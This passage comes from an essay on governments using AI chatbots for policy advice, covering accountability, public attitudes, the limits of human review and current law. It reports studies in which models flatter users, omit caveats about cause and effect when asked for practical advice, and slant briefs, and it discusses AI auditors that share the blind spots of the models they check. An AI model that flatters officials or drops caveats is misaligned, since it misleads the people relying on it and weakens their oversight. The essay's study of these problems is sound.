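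The accountability argument is therefore strongest when nobody in the ministry could defend the decision without going back to the chatbot. If the minister can explain to a parliamentary committee why the exemption starts on 1 January 2027, and answer follow-up questions, it matters much less whether the chatbot first suggested the date.

### Whose reasons are they?

Laws also bind the people who voted against them. According to the publicity argument, the state owes those people its real reasons, so that they can judge whether it has treated them fairly and can argue back. The reasons a chatbot gives after a decision may have played no part in it. If a city is exempt from a housing law because of a coalition deal but the official reason is its vacancy rate, a tenant could prove the figure wrong without changing the decision.

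Humans, too, often write their justifications after they decide, and ministers rarely say publicly that they did something to keep a coalition partner happy. A stronger version of this reply is that the government owes citizens a good reason that it will stand by, rather than an account of its motives. Once the minister has cited the vacancy rate, her opponents can demand that the exemption end if the rate falls to the level of other cities.

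This is a good reply, but justifications used to be harder to produce. An official who couldn't find a respectable reason for exempting one city might have had to tell the minister so, and she might have dropped the idea. A chatbot will usually supply a reason that reads well, as the models did for the Romanian church money, so the ministry could lose a useful warning. Nobody has measured how often such warnings stopped bad decisions.

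Secrecy by itself is a weaker ground for complaint, since cabinets deliberate in private too. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper on rule by algorithms, similarly argues that a system's opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights. The privacy of the minister's chat becomes a problem if it keeps a tenant from learning what she needs to know to dispute the exemption.

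Sætra goes further and suggests that people may not need to understand how a system works if it reaches the goals they set. Most politicians, after all, can't follow the technical reasoning behind an economist's tax reform. But a second economist can check that reasoning before the reform takes effect. If a rent law can be judged only by its results, a tenant may have moved out before those results are known.

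A minister can also use AI to attribute her reasons to the public. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine systems that summarise what large groups of people want. They argue that there is no single public will to measure, because every summary depends on choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They would use such summaries to show possible directions, and they warn against using them to rationalise outcomes afterwards. A minister who has already chosen a cap could ask for a summary of the 4,000 consultation responses that emphasises demand for one. Such a summary would be harder to dispute than a vacancy rate, because she would be quoting citizens' own words.

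### An influence nobody elected

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that citizens should share control of the state equally. If a chatbot's framing repeatedly moves decisions in one direction, and citizens cannot choose or correct the model, they have lost some of that control.

Citizens can lose control over a decision without anyone else gaining it. If ministers settled close decisions by tossing a coin, every citizen would have less control, but no citizen would have more than another. An unintended slant in an AI system's advice is similar, except that it may favour the same group, such as landlords, every time. The complaint about unequal control is stronger when a supplier or a government can adjust the slant and ordinary citizens can't. Sætra accepts this point even though he defends rule by AI. He writes that putting AI in power in a sense puts its makers in power, and that most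 of them have clear profit goals.

But nobody elected the landlords' association, the consultancy that modelled the rents or the civil servant who wrote last year's brief either. Consultancies are also privately owned, like the chatbot. The difference in scale is one of degree, because a large consultancy can also advise many governments, although a lobbyist has to get a separate meeting with each minister.

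The invisibility of a chatbot's influence matters more. A minister knows who employs the landlords' lobbyist, so she can discount what he tells her, and some countries make him register the meeting. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with a statement of whose interests it serves. The public may not see a civil servant's influence either, but he works under rules that parliament can change.

Uniformity is probably the biggest difference between AI advice and lobbying. When landlords lobby, tenants have a reason to lobby back. If the ministry, the opposition and the newspapers all get the same framing from the same model, nobody may notice that there is anything to oppose. It is unclear how often this happens, because different models often disagree. But the government and the opposition can use the same chatbot on a bill without anyone thinking it odd, whereas a consultancy that advised both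 would cause a scandal.

None of this sets a precise limit on acceptable influence. The political theorist Josh Simons, whose view is discussed in a Boston Review essay (2024), holds that political equality can't be settled by a formula and depends on concrete threats to some citizens' capacity to function as equals. By that standard, a model does harm if it repeatedly files disabled tenants' letters under "maintenance", but not if it merely favors short sentences.

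### What politicians might stop practising

Politicians learn to define problems partly by proposing wrong definitions and hearing people object. If the first definition always comes from a chatbot, the housing adviser gets less practice, and in ten years the ministry may have nobody who can frame a housing problem without a chatbot. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success": AI works well at first, so the government relies on it more, loses its own expertise, and finds it hard to go back. This is a theoretical prediction. Their experiment tested how the public reacts to dependency, not whether officials lose skills.

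Sætra's account of rule by AI suggests a more hopeful outcome, in which AI handles the technical work and politics can focus on the values a society wants to pursue. More people could understand and debate those values. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people saw its results as fairer.

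Values and technical work cannot be neatly separated in the rent decision, because the exemption's starting date is a technical detail that contains a political choice. Noticing such choices is one of the skills that politicians could lose.

Even when AI helps politicians make good decisions, democracy could lose some of the disagreement it depends on. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chapter whose central message is that democracy must remain a human practice of judgement, disagreement and responsibility. Sætra himself sounds more cautious in a later essay, *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*. He writes that deliberation is not simply a way to find the best outcome, but also what happens when citizens meet, are puzzled by one another and become curious. A legislator who asks a chatbot for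 the other side's case will get the arguments, but she won't find out which of them her opponent would give up in a compromise.

AI can also help people who disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, probably by raising points they had missed. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which an LLM suggested less hostile wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and those who accepted them reported better conversations and more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. But the people in that experiment were still talking to each other, so it offers little reassurance about a minister who reads a summary instead of meeting the tenants' union.

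### The case for using AI

AI advice should be compared with how politicians make decisions now, rather than with an ideal minister who has time to read everything and staff who know the subject. Many legislators have one evening to understand an amendment. Summerfield and colleagues point out that politicians already rely heavily on experts, stakeholders and advocates for briefings. An LLM could summarise large amounts of data for them, suggest policies, draft bills and look for loopholes, which might help legislatures pass more effective laws. They also warn that it could help somebody insert "micro-legislation", small changes of wording that alter what a law does. A legislator is more likely to catch such a change if she has a similar tool.

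AI could also make politicians less dependent on lobbyists. Suppose a member of parliament has to vote on whether the rent cap should cover furnished rooms, and her only briefing is from the landlords' association. A chatbot can tell her within a minute what students' groups are likely to say and which questions the briefing leaves out. The answer may be slanted, especially if the association's own pages dominate the search results. But she would have a second source, and she could put the missing questions to the association.

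Time savings alone do not show that opposition parties would benefit most from AI, though they might, because they have fewer staff. Suppose the ministry has 20 housing analysts and an opposition party has one. In the British evidence review described earlier, using AI cut the work by 23 per cent. If AI saved every analyst that much time, the ministry would free up the equivalent of 4.6 analysts and the opposition party 0.23, so the ministry would still have 20 times as much analyst time.

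The opposition gains more than the ministry only if its extra hours are worth more. That is plausible, because another brief on a subject the ministry has studied for months may add little, while the opposition's analyst could examine an amendment that her party would otherwise have voted on without studying. Parliament as a whole would benefit if she found a mistake. But an office with one analyst is less likely to have a specialist who can spot a chatbot's errors, so those errors may mislead the opposition more easily than the ministry.

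Citizens could benefit too. A small team may not be able to read 4,000 consultation responses closely, but Summerfield and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise the views of thousands of people and show how a decision might affect different groups, including minorities. It could then bring the twelve disabled tenants' letters to the minister's attention instead of hiding them. If the ministry refuses such help to keep the decision purely human, it puts those tenants at a disadvantage without asking whether they accept it.

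Sætra makes the boldest case. His argument has three premises:

1. People should evaluate policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. Governments should implement the policies that do best by those values.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic issues.

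He imagines a "magical decision box" that reliably outperforms experts at reaching whatever goals people give it, although nobody understands how. If it works, refusing to use it means knowingly choosing worse policies. He considers objections about participation, legitimacy, morality, transparency and accountability, and concludes that none of them defeats the argument as long as people keep democratic control of society's basic goals, somebody supervises the system, and there is a backup if it fails.

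Sætra calls the defence shallow because it leaves out many problems, including bias. The third premise is also an assumption, and he did not believe the AI of 2020 could support such a system. A University of Oslo profile presents his conclusion partly as a challenge to supporters of democracy, who might need new and stronger arguments if they think human involvement in politics is important.

This defence of letting AI make policy depends on conditions that informal AI advice often fails to meet, even though a minister who takes advice keeps the final say. The conditions are that people decide the goals openly and a council oversees the AI. No such council oversees the housing minister's chatbot, and the chatbot helped to define the problem, which is part of choosing the goal. Openly granting AI limited authority could therefore be easier to defend than habitually asking a chatbot in private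 what the problem is.

The strongest case for AI is that it can find evidence, options and loopholes that people have overlooked. The minister can get these benefits without hiding where an idea came from or adopting a reason she can't defend on her own.

### What citizens accept

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) provide the most direct evidence on public attitudes to politicians' use of AI. In November 2024 they surveyed people in Britain and Japan, and analysed the answers of the 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents who completed every relevant question. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

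| Average support, from 1 to 5 | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

People in both countries preferred AI as an adviser to AI as a replacement, but all four average ratings were below the midpoint of 3. Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest rating to AI assistance, and nearly four in five gave it to AI decisions. The first question described the decisions as "better". Some respondents may not have believed that, but others may have accepted it and still objected, as the procedural view would predict.

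The analysis left out anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, about a quarter of the British sample, so the averages could be somewhat too high or too low. The survey questions were also about AI in general, so the results do not show whether people would object less to a chatbot that checks a bill for loopholes than to one that defines the housing problem.

Respondents' answers were closely linked to their attitudes to AI itself. Britons who saw AI as beneficial were more willing to let it help members of parliament, and those who said it scared them were less willing. British graduates were more supportive of AI assistance than non-graduates but, once the researchers accounted for general attitudes to AI, less supportive of AI decisions. Right-leaning Britons were somewhat more favourable to both. In Japan, the researchers found no significant effect of ideology in their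 statistical analysis, although the paper's discussion section says support is higher on the left.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes similar findings from a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. People saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them, and consistently saw decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate.

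Support for using AI in public services is also limited. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 British adults for Nesta, an innovation charity. Only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 per cent thought that AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it.

Wuttke and colleagues tested whether good results would win people over to AI in government. Their 1,198 British participants read descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions, handled by either people or AI. When the description stressed the benefits of AI, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. Apparently, people could welcome a better service and still feel that they had less say.

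Other participants also read about one of three risks: that the state would become dependent on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Trust then fell below its level for human administration, and the feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4. The descriptions were quite stark, so the results show how people react to hearing about the risks, not how likely the risks are. The three examples also concern administration, where people may judge AI mainly by its performance. Pickering and colleagues argue that in parliament, people also expect a clear chain of human responsibility.

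Opposition may soften as people get used to AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that people who know more about AI are more optimistic about governments using it, as are people who trust their government. But this may be because people who already like AI learn more about it, and Wuttke's experiment suggests that what they learn matters. People may become more favourable when they learn that AI can summarise 4,000 letters in an afternoon, but not necessarily when they learn that the ministry can no longer read the letters without it.

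## Is it enough that a person reviews the output?

The usual safeguard against bad AI advice is for a person to read it before anyone acts on it. Britain, Germany and Switzerland all expect their officials to do this.

The UK Government's *AI Playbook* (2025) calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". Under the Playbook, people must validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced, and staff who use an AI tool should check that its output is accurate, lawful, and not discriminatory or harmful. The Playbook names healthcare, policing and justice as high-risk areas, so it is unclear whether a decision on a rent cap would count.

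The German digital ministry's (BMDS) guidelines for federal staff, *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, make officials as responsible for work they do with AI as for any other work. Officials must use their own expertise to check AI-generated content, and how thoroughly they check depends on its purpose. For research, the guidelines suggest checking whether the information and sources are correct and whether the text contains personal data. They also tell staff to look for bias, such as discriminatory content or systematic errors. Agencies can weigh the effort of checking against the quality it adds.

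The Swiss Federal Administration's *Fact sheet on the use of generative AI tools* (2024) requires staff to check results for accuracy and completeness, compare them with other sources, and be able to "justify at all times" any decision they base on them. The rules come from a working group in the government's Competence Network for AI.

AlgorithmWatch objects that governments tell officials to review AI output without telling them how to find slant that fact-checking would miss. An official who skims a brief and approves it is technically a human in the loop, but she hasn't reviewed its substance. AlgorithmWatch adds that the British rules rely on reviewers being able to tell which parts came from the AI, although research it cites finds that undocumented use is already widespread in public administration.

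The criticism is slightly too broad, because the German guidelines give example questions and the Swiss fact sheet includes a question about completeness. But a brief with accurate figures, real sources and no personal data passes both German questions even if it leaves out the housing allowance. To check for completeness, the housing adviser has to know all the options, and she may have used the chatbot because she didn't know them.

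The Swiss duty to justify decisions is the most demanding of these rules, and AlgorithmWatch calls it promising. But a chatbot can write the justification too, as in the Romanian experiment, and this weakness remains unless the official also has to answer questions without the chatbot's help.

Some of the guidance also focuses more on what officials type in than on how the answers influence them. The German guidelines allow staff to request a summary of a topic or ideas for an argument in a public speech, even from the least secure systems. The Swiss fact sheet encourages a "quick and light-hearted dive into a new topic". These uses need not expose confidential data, but they let the chatbot frame an issue before the official has formed her own view.

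### How well do people review advice?

Most research on reviewers concerns rulings on individuals, where software makes a prediction and an official decides what to do with it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested two ways such a reviewer can fail. One is automation bias, which they studied as following an algorithm despite warning signs from other sources. The other is selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits a prejudice.

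In three experiments in the Netherlands, some people received a prediction from an algorithm and others received an equivalent one from a human expert. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. But in the second, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

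The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the officials were unusually alert to discrimination because the childcare benefits scandal had recently exposed the discriminatory results of an algorithm Dutch authorities relied on. If so, reviewers can improve when they know what kind of error to expect. But the researchers did not test civil servants before the scandal, so this explanation remains a guess.

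The finding about automation bias is less reassuring than it sounds, because it rests on a comparison:

extra trust in the machine = share who follow the algorithm − share who follow the human expert.

If 80 per cent of people follow the machine's advice despite warning signs, and 80 per cent do the same with a human adviser, the difference is zero, even though most people ignored the warnings. The experiments therefore show that people trusted the machine no more than a human, but not that they reviewed its advice well.

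Selective adherence may matter more in politics. These experiments did not test whether it extends from stereotypes to political beliefs. If it does, a minister will look hardest at a brief that contradicts her and approve one that agrees with her, which is the kind a sycophantic chatbot produces.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight that the policies expect. He also argued that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of fixing the system. He would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. The British Playbook comes close to this by instructing departments to make sure that reviewers can "effectively identify risks and intervene". A ministry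 could test its reviewers by planting slanted briefs among ordinary ones and counting how many they catch.

### Fluent text and short deadlines

Bad writing in a brief used to be a warning sign. If the paragraph on construction was vague, the official who wrote it probably didn't know much about construction, and the minister could ask him about it. A chatbot writes just as smoothly about things it has little evidence for. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, points out that fluent explanations make advice more credible. People who can't verify claims in a particular field therefore have little basis for judging what an LLM tells them about it.

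Okumura's own experiments show that a model may also leave out the caveats that would prompt a reader to check. They tested whether four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would warn that a correlation does not prove a cause. If cities with rent caps build fewer flats, for example, the caps may have discouraged developers, or a housing shortage may have led those cities to adopt caps. The six test scenarios were about companies and organisations adopting AI, and in each one the evidence was too weak to establish a cause.

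When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models gave an adequate warning in 91.7 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the model. When prompted for practical advice about the same figures, they did so in only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent. Only one of the 200 answers to requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale contained such a warning. A minister's office makes requests like these. However, the scenarios were not about public policy, so the rates for a housing brief could differ.

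People under time pressure are less likely to supply the missing caveat. Okumura cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on automated support in aviation, medicine and the military largely to how people divide their attention. They found that people skip independent checks especially when they have a lot to deal with at once.

Suppose a chatbot summarizes eight sources in less than a minute, and the adviser needs 20 minutes to read each one. Checking them all would take two hours and 40 minutes. If the minister wants the brief by noon, the adviser will probably open only the two sources that look most important. She is also more likely to check the claims in front of her than to search for evidence the chatbot left out. Medaglia (2025), quoted by AlgorithmWatch, calls accepting an unchecked claim an "error of commission" and overlooking a gap an "error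 of omission".

Adding reviewers helps less when each one relies on the one before. The adviser's manager may assume the adviser checked the sources, and the minister may assume the manager questioned the options. AlgorithmWatch, citing the Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that nobody may consider the trade-offs when chatbot answers pass up such a chain.

### Do warnings make people more careful?

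A simple way to help reviewers is to show them a warning, as Redbox did under every answer. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label can protect people from flattery.

Researchers recruited 2,800 people and analysed the results of 2,610. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's also warned that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

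The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two more explicit labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but had no clear effect on what they thought of their own conduct. The table gives the differences from the group without a label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
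| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The labels lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the margins of error include an effect of up to about 0.2 on that belief. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the labels had no influence on people's judgement, but any protection they gave was small.

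Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A label may affect how people consciously assess the chatbot, but flattery works by making them feel understood, and none of the labels reduced that feeling. People may also accept that a warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them. Or the label may make them wrongly believe they understand how the system works, which can make them rely on it more.

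The participants were judging their own behaviour in a quarrel with a friend, which is very different from reviewing a document about a rent cap. Other evidence is closer to politics. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. In the partisan-chatbot experiment by Fisher's team, people who noticed the chatbot's bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't.

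These results also cast doubt on training, which both the German and the Swiss governments rely on. The German guidelines say that staff must learn what AI systems can and cannot do so that they check the output regularly, which should reduce automation bias. But in an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Longer training on particular errors might work better. The Dutch civil servants may be an example, although they had experienced a national scandal rather than taken a course.

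### Twenty-two hours for 50,000 submissions

The British government's Consult tool, which sorts consultation responses into themes, shows what human review can involve when there is a lot to read. On one occasion it sorted more than 50,000 submissions, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. If they had read every submission, they would have had

22 × 3,600 seconds / 50,000 = about 1.6 seconds for each.

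Nobody can read a letter in that time, so the experts must have checked a sample, or checked the themes instead of the individual submissions. That is sensible because reading all 50,000 at two minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 45 weeks of one person's work, and the tool would then save little time. People who sort thousands of letters by hand also make mistakes and disagree with one another.

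What the experts can find depends on how they check. If they spent two minutes on each submission, they could read 660, or 1.3 per cent of the total. A random sample of that size gives a good estimate of how often the tool errs. If the tool had put 10 per cent of the sampled submissions under the wrong theme, the error rate across all submissions would probably be between about 8 and 12 per cent.

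The same sample would be poor at finding a small group whose concern the tool had lost. Suppose that twelve of the 50,000 submissions raised the point made by the disabled tenants in the rent consultation. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0132)¹² = about 15 per cent.

Even then, the expert might not see a problem. A letter about adapting a bathroom does concern maintenance, so "maintenance" looks like the correct theme when she reads that letter alone. She would have to read several such letters together to realise that they raise a separate issue.

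Checking the list of themes has a similar weakness. An expert can see that two themes overlap or that one has a misleading name, but the list doesn't show what is missing. She will notice that a theme raised by disabled tenants is missing only if she already expects them to have something particular to say.

To judge whether a tool is safe for this work, a ministry needs to know its accuracy on small and unusual groups of responses as well as on the whole set. A tool that sorted 3,988 of the 4,000 rent responses correctly and misfiled only the twelve letters from disabled tenants would be 99.7 per cent accurate, but it would have hidden the one concern that the minister was least likely to hear about from anyone else.

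### Can a second AI system do the checking?

A second AI system could reread all 50,000 submissions without tiring or skipping the last hundred. The British trade department already uses AI to review the papers that officials send to ministers. The German guidelines note that using different AI systems in parallel can help identify each system's errors, distortions and weaknesses.

Okumura's second experiment gives some support to AI review. After each model had given practical advice, Okumura asked it in the same conversation to reconsider its judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships". The models then gave adequate warnings about causation in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Evidently they could give these warnings but had left them out until prompted. Okumura suggests having one AI system write proposals and another audit their causal claims, but the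 experiment did not test that arrangement, because each model reviewed its own answer.

Another limitation of the test is that the evidence was inadequate in every scenario, so a model that objected to every causal claim would have got a perfect score. The request to reconsider also hinted that something was wrong, and a sycophantic model might agree for that reason alone. To find out whether a model is a good auditor, researchers would need to include well-supported claims and check whether it accepts them.

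False alarms matter because somebody has to deal with them. Suppose 20 of a ministry's 100 briefs are slanted. An auditor that flags all 20, along with 72 of the 80 sound ones, produces 92 warnings, and officials on a deadline will soon start to ignore them.

The other danger is that the auditor makes the same mistake as the system it is auditing. The chance that a slanted brief gets through is

P(slanted and missed) = P(slanted) × P(missed, given that it is slanted).

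If the auditor misses a quarter of the slanted briefs, five of the 20 reach the minister. If it has largely the same blind spots as the first model and misses 80 per cent, 16 reach her. She may also trust those 16 more than she would have without an audit.

Two models can share an error for several reasons. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, and an argument that is rare in that text is likely to be rare in both models' answers. Developers also train most models to be helpful in similar ways. This could explain why all four of Okumura's models dropped the caution from their answers when the prompt asked for practical advice, with no statistically significant difference between them. A model that audits another model's brief also starts from that brief's framing, because the brief is part of its prompt. The auditor can add new biases too, such as judging a text differently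 depending on its stated source or preferring longer texts.

Switching to another company's model may therefore help less than asking a different question. Any of Okumura's four models would probably have given the housing adviser a confident recommendation, and most would have raised the missing caveat if she had asked about cause and effect. But to ask that, she has to know that causation is the weak point, and an auditor told only to "check this brief" may miss it too.

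## Which decisions should be checked, and at what point?

A ministry can't examine every AI answer in depth. If it tried, it would lose most of the time the AI saves, and tired reviewers would start approving briefs they hadn't read. But if it waits for complaints, it will check very little. It therefore needs a rule for which decisions to check and at what stage of the work.

### Influence and stakes

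Helming and Marsh base their rule on influence. They use their five questions, about the goal, interests, causes, options and justification, to decide both whether a decision is AI-assisted and whether the work needs a check. As an example of influence, they give two answers to a question about the best way to reduce city traffic. One recommends a congestion charge because it cuts peak traffic by 15 to 25 per cent, and the other recommends more public transport because it serves all income levels equally. Both are factually defensible, but the first takes "best" to mean most efficient and the second takes it to mean fairest. Either answer could therefore affect the goal and whose interests count.

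An official applies the test to a whole piece of work, such as a brief, rather than to each prompt. She does this at the start, and again if her use of the chatbot changes, for example from copying rent figures to judging which matter.

Asking what the output could affect is sensible, because it is usually impossible to prove that it did affect something. But the test allows only a yes or no answer, so a brief on bicycle parking can need the same check as one on rent caps. Users also apply the test to their own work, and they have a reason to answer "no" because a "yes" means more work for them. Nobody else may ever see their answer. A ministry could fix this with little effort by asking for a one-line note of each "no" and reviewing a few of them later.

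In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, divides the work of American federal agencies into three types. Rulings on individuals, such as whether an applicant's medical condition counts as a disability, apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of cases. Technical rules, such as air quality standards, combine scientific evidence with economic analysis. Value-laden decisions settle prominent disputes, such as how much privacy to give up for security. He expects AI to help most with individual rulings and sees the gravest risks in value-laden decisions, which need a democratic mandate that no technical system can supply.

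Caputo warns that when an AI system supposedly settles such a dispute without people taking part, the result may be "values laundering", in which the system's apparent neutrality hides a choice between values. He notes that critics have accused scientific advisers of something similar.

Suppose the housing adviser asks a chatbot whether a rent cap is worth its cost. To use made-up figures, the cap saves tenants €100 million now but costs future tenants €200 million in 20 years, because developers build fewer homes. To compare the two sums, an economist reduces the later one by a yearly discount rate r:

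value today = 200 / (1 + r)²⁰

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the future cost is worth €111 million today, so the cap does more harm than good. At 5 per cent, the cost is worth €75 million, and the cap looks worthwhile. The choice of rate depends partly on how much weight future tenants deserve compared with present ones. If the chatbot uses 5 per cent and the brief says only that the benefits exceed the costs, the minister will mistake a value judgement for a calculation. Caputo would prefer AI to state such assumptions and show how the conclusion changes under different ones.

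The example also shows why a ministry shouldn't check only the decisions that look political. A cost-benefit analysis looks technical, but Caputo himself points out that discount rates contain value judgements. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, go further, arguing that all policy decisions involve competing values. If they are right, a ministry can't choose which decisions to check by asking whether values conflict.

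The two approaches work better together. A team can use influence to decide whether a brief needs a check, and the stakes to decide how thorough the check should be. The stakes are high when some group could lose a lot, when the decision would be hard to reverse, or when the AI's answer settles a dispute about values. Suppose a team writes 40 briefs a month, 30 of which pass the influence test. Checking all 30 for three hours each would take 90 hours. Spending three hours on each of the six with the highest stakes and half an hour on each of the others would take 30 hours.

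### Simulated populations

For some uses of AI, checking the output may come too late. In an LLM agent simulation, a model plays many characters who respond to a policy as residents might. Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want governments to meet three conditions before such simulations inform policy.

Using simulations of people to guide policy raises two main worries. A simulation of immigrants that is accurate enough to improve public services could also help a hostile government plan deportations. And policymakers can seldom compare a simulation's forecasts with reality, since they never see what would have happened under the policies they rejected.

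The preconditions concern neutrality, participation and accountability:

- Policymakers should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral finding. It should play a significant role only if its developers have tested it against the group's own accounts, calibrated it with data that the group helped to produce, and disclosed which differences within the group it cannot capture.
- The people it represents should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. They should also have a formal chance to contest the interpretation before the results inform a recommendation.
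- The official record should show who made each important choice. Whoever commissioned the simulation should not control its validation, and affected people need a clear form of recourse.

Luo and colleagues argue for these demanding conditions but don't test them. A ministry with eight weeks to decide on a rent cap could hardly design a simulation together with disabled tenants. If it can't meet the conditions, Luo and colleagues say it should leave the group out and state this prominently in the policy record. This is honest, but it could make a group that the ministry already overlooks even easier to ignore. But if the ministry simulates the group anyway and records an imperfect result, later models may treat that result as an established baseline.

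An adviser who asks a chatbot how disabled tenants would react to a rent cap is running a crude version of such a simulation. The full preconditions would be excessive if she only wants to prepare for a meeting with those tenants, but they make more sense if she skips the meeting and puts the answer in the brief as evidence of what tenants want.

### What the law covers

Laws on AI in government mostly have other triggers, and they rarely reach a minister who asks a chatbot for policy advice.

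The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. No listed use covers advice to ministers on policy. The adviser's chat about rents therefore falls outside the list, and probably would even if the ministry had built a tool for rent policy.

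A system that helps a judge interpret the law or apply it to a case can be high-risk even if it doesn't recommend a ruling, but the high-risk list doesn't include systems that help a minister decide what the law should be. Among policy decisions, redrawing constituency boundaries may come closest to being covered, since the Commission mentions it as a way to influence an election. But people must also be directly exposed to the system's output, and a mapping tool that only officials see may not meet that condition.

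The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The changes to the article on classification concern safety components in products, so they don't bring policy advice into scope. The regulation also softens a duty that applies to users of AI more generally. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support it. An organisation could meet this duty with a training course, without anyone checking a brief. The rules for the listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

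Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant someone a permit. Departments use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels, and higher levels carry stricter requirements. Advice on a general rent law falls outside the directive, but a ministry could use similar graded levels for its own checks.

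In the United States, the main question is how much a decision depends on AI output. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them (about 12 per cent) as high-impact. A national rent rule would have significant effects, but an official could usually say that the chatbot was only one of several sources. AI policy advice would therefore probably fall outside the definition unless an agency relied on it heavily.

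The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has the broadest wording. It covers public authorities' use of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States that join must adopt measures that seek to prevent AI from undermining the integrity and effectiveness of democratic institutions. This could cover a cabinet's habitual reliance on a chatbot. But states have wide freedom to choose their measures, so the convention doesn't require a housing ministry to check any particular brief.

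Except for the convention, these rules apply when a decision affects an individual, the system has a listed purpose, or its output largely determined the decision. Policy advice from a general chatbot often meets none of these conditions. Until the law changes, governments and parliaments will have to write their own rule. It should depend on how people use the chatbot, because they can use the same product to correct a letter or to define a housing problem.

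### Why few alarms go off

A ministry also has to decide whether to look for problems itself or respond to complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz called these approaches police patrols and fire alarms, and argued that Congress has good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Overseers who patrol spend much of their time on actions that harm nobody, and they miss many harmful ones because they examine only a sample.

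But alarms work much less well against hidden influence. To raise an alarm about AI advice, someone has to notice that a decision has harmed her and suspect that AI played a part. A housing charity can see that the rent bill contains no housing allowance, but it can't tell whether the minister rejected the idea or never saw it. A journalist who obtains the brief may find nothing to report if every fact in it is correct.

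Complaints are more likely when an official cites a report that doesn't exist or leaves a chatbot's offer of further help in a published document. A ministry that relies on complaints to choose which decisions to check will therefore mostly catch officials who use AI carelessly. It will also hear more from organised groups. A landlords' association can pay someone to study every clause of a bill, while tenants in different cities who are affected by the same clause may not know about each other.

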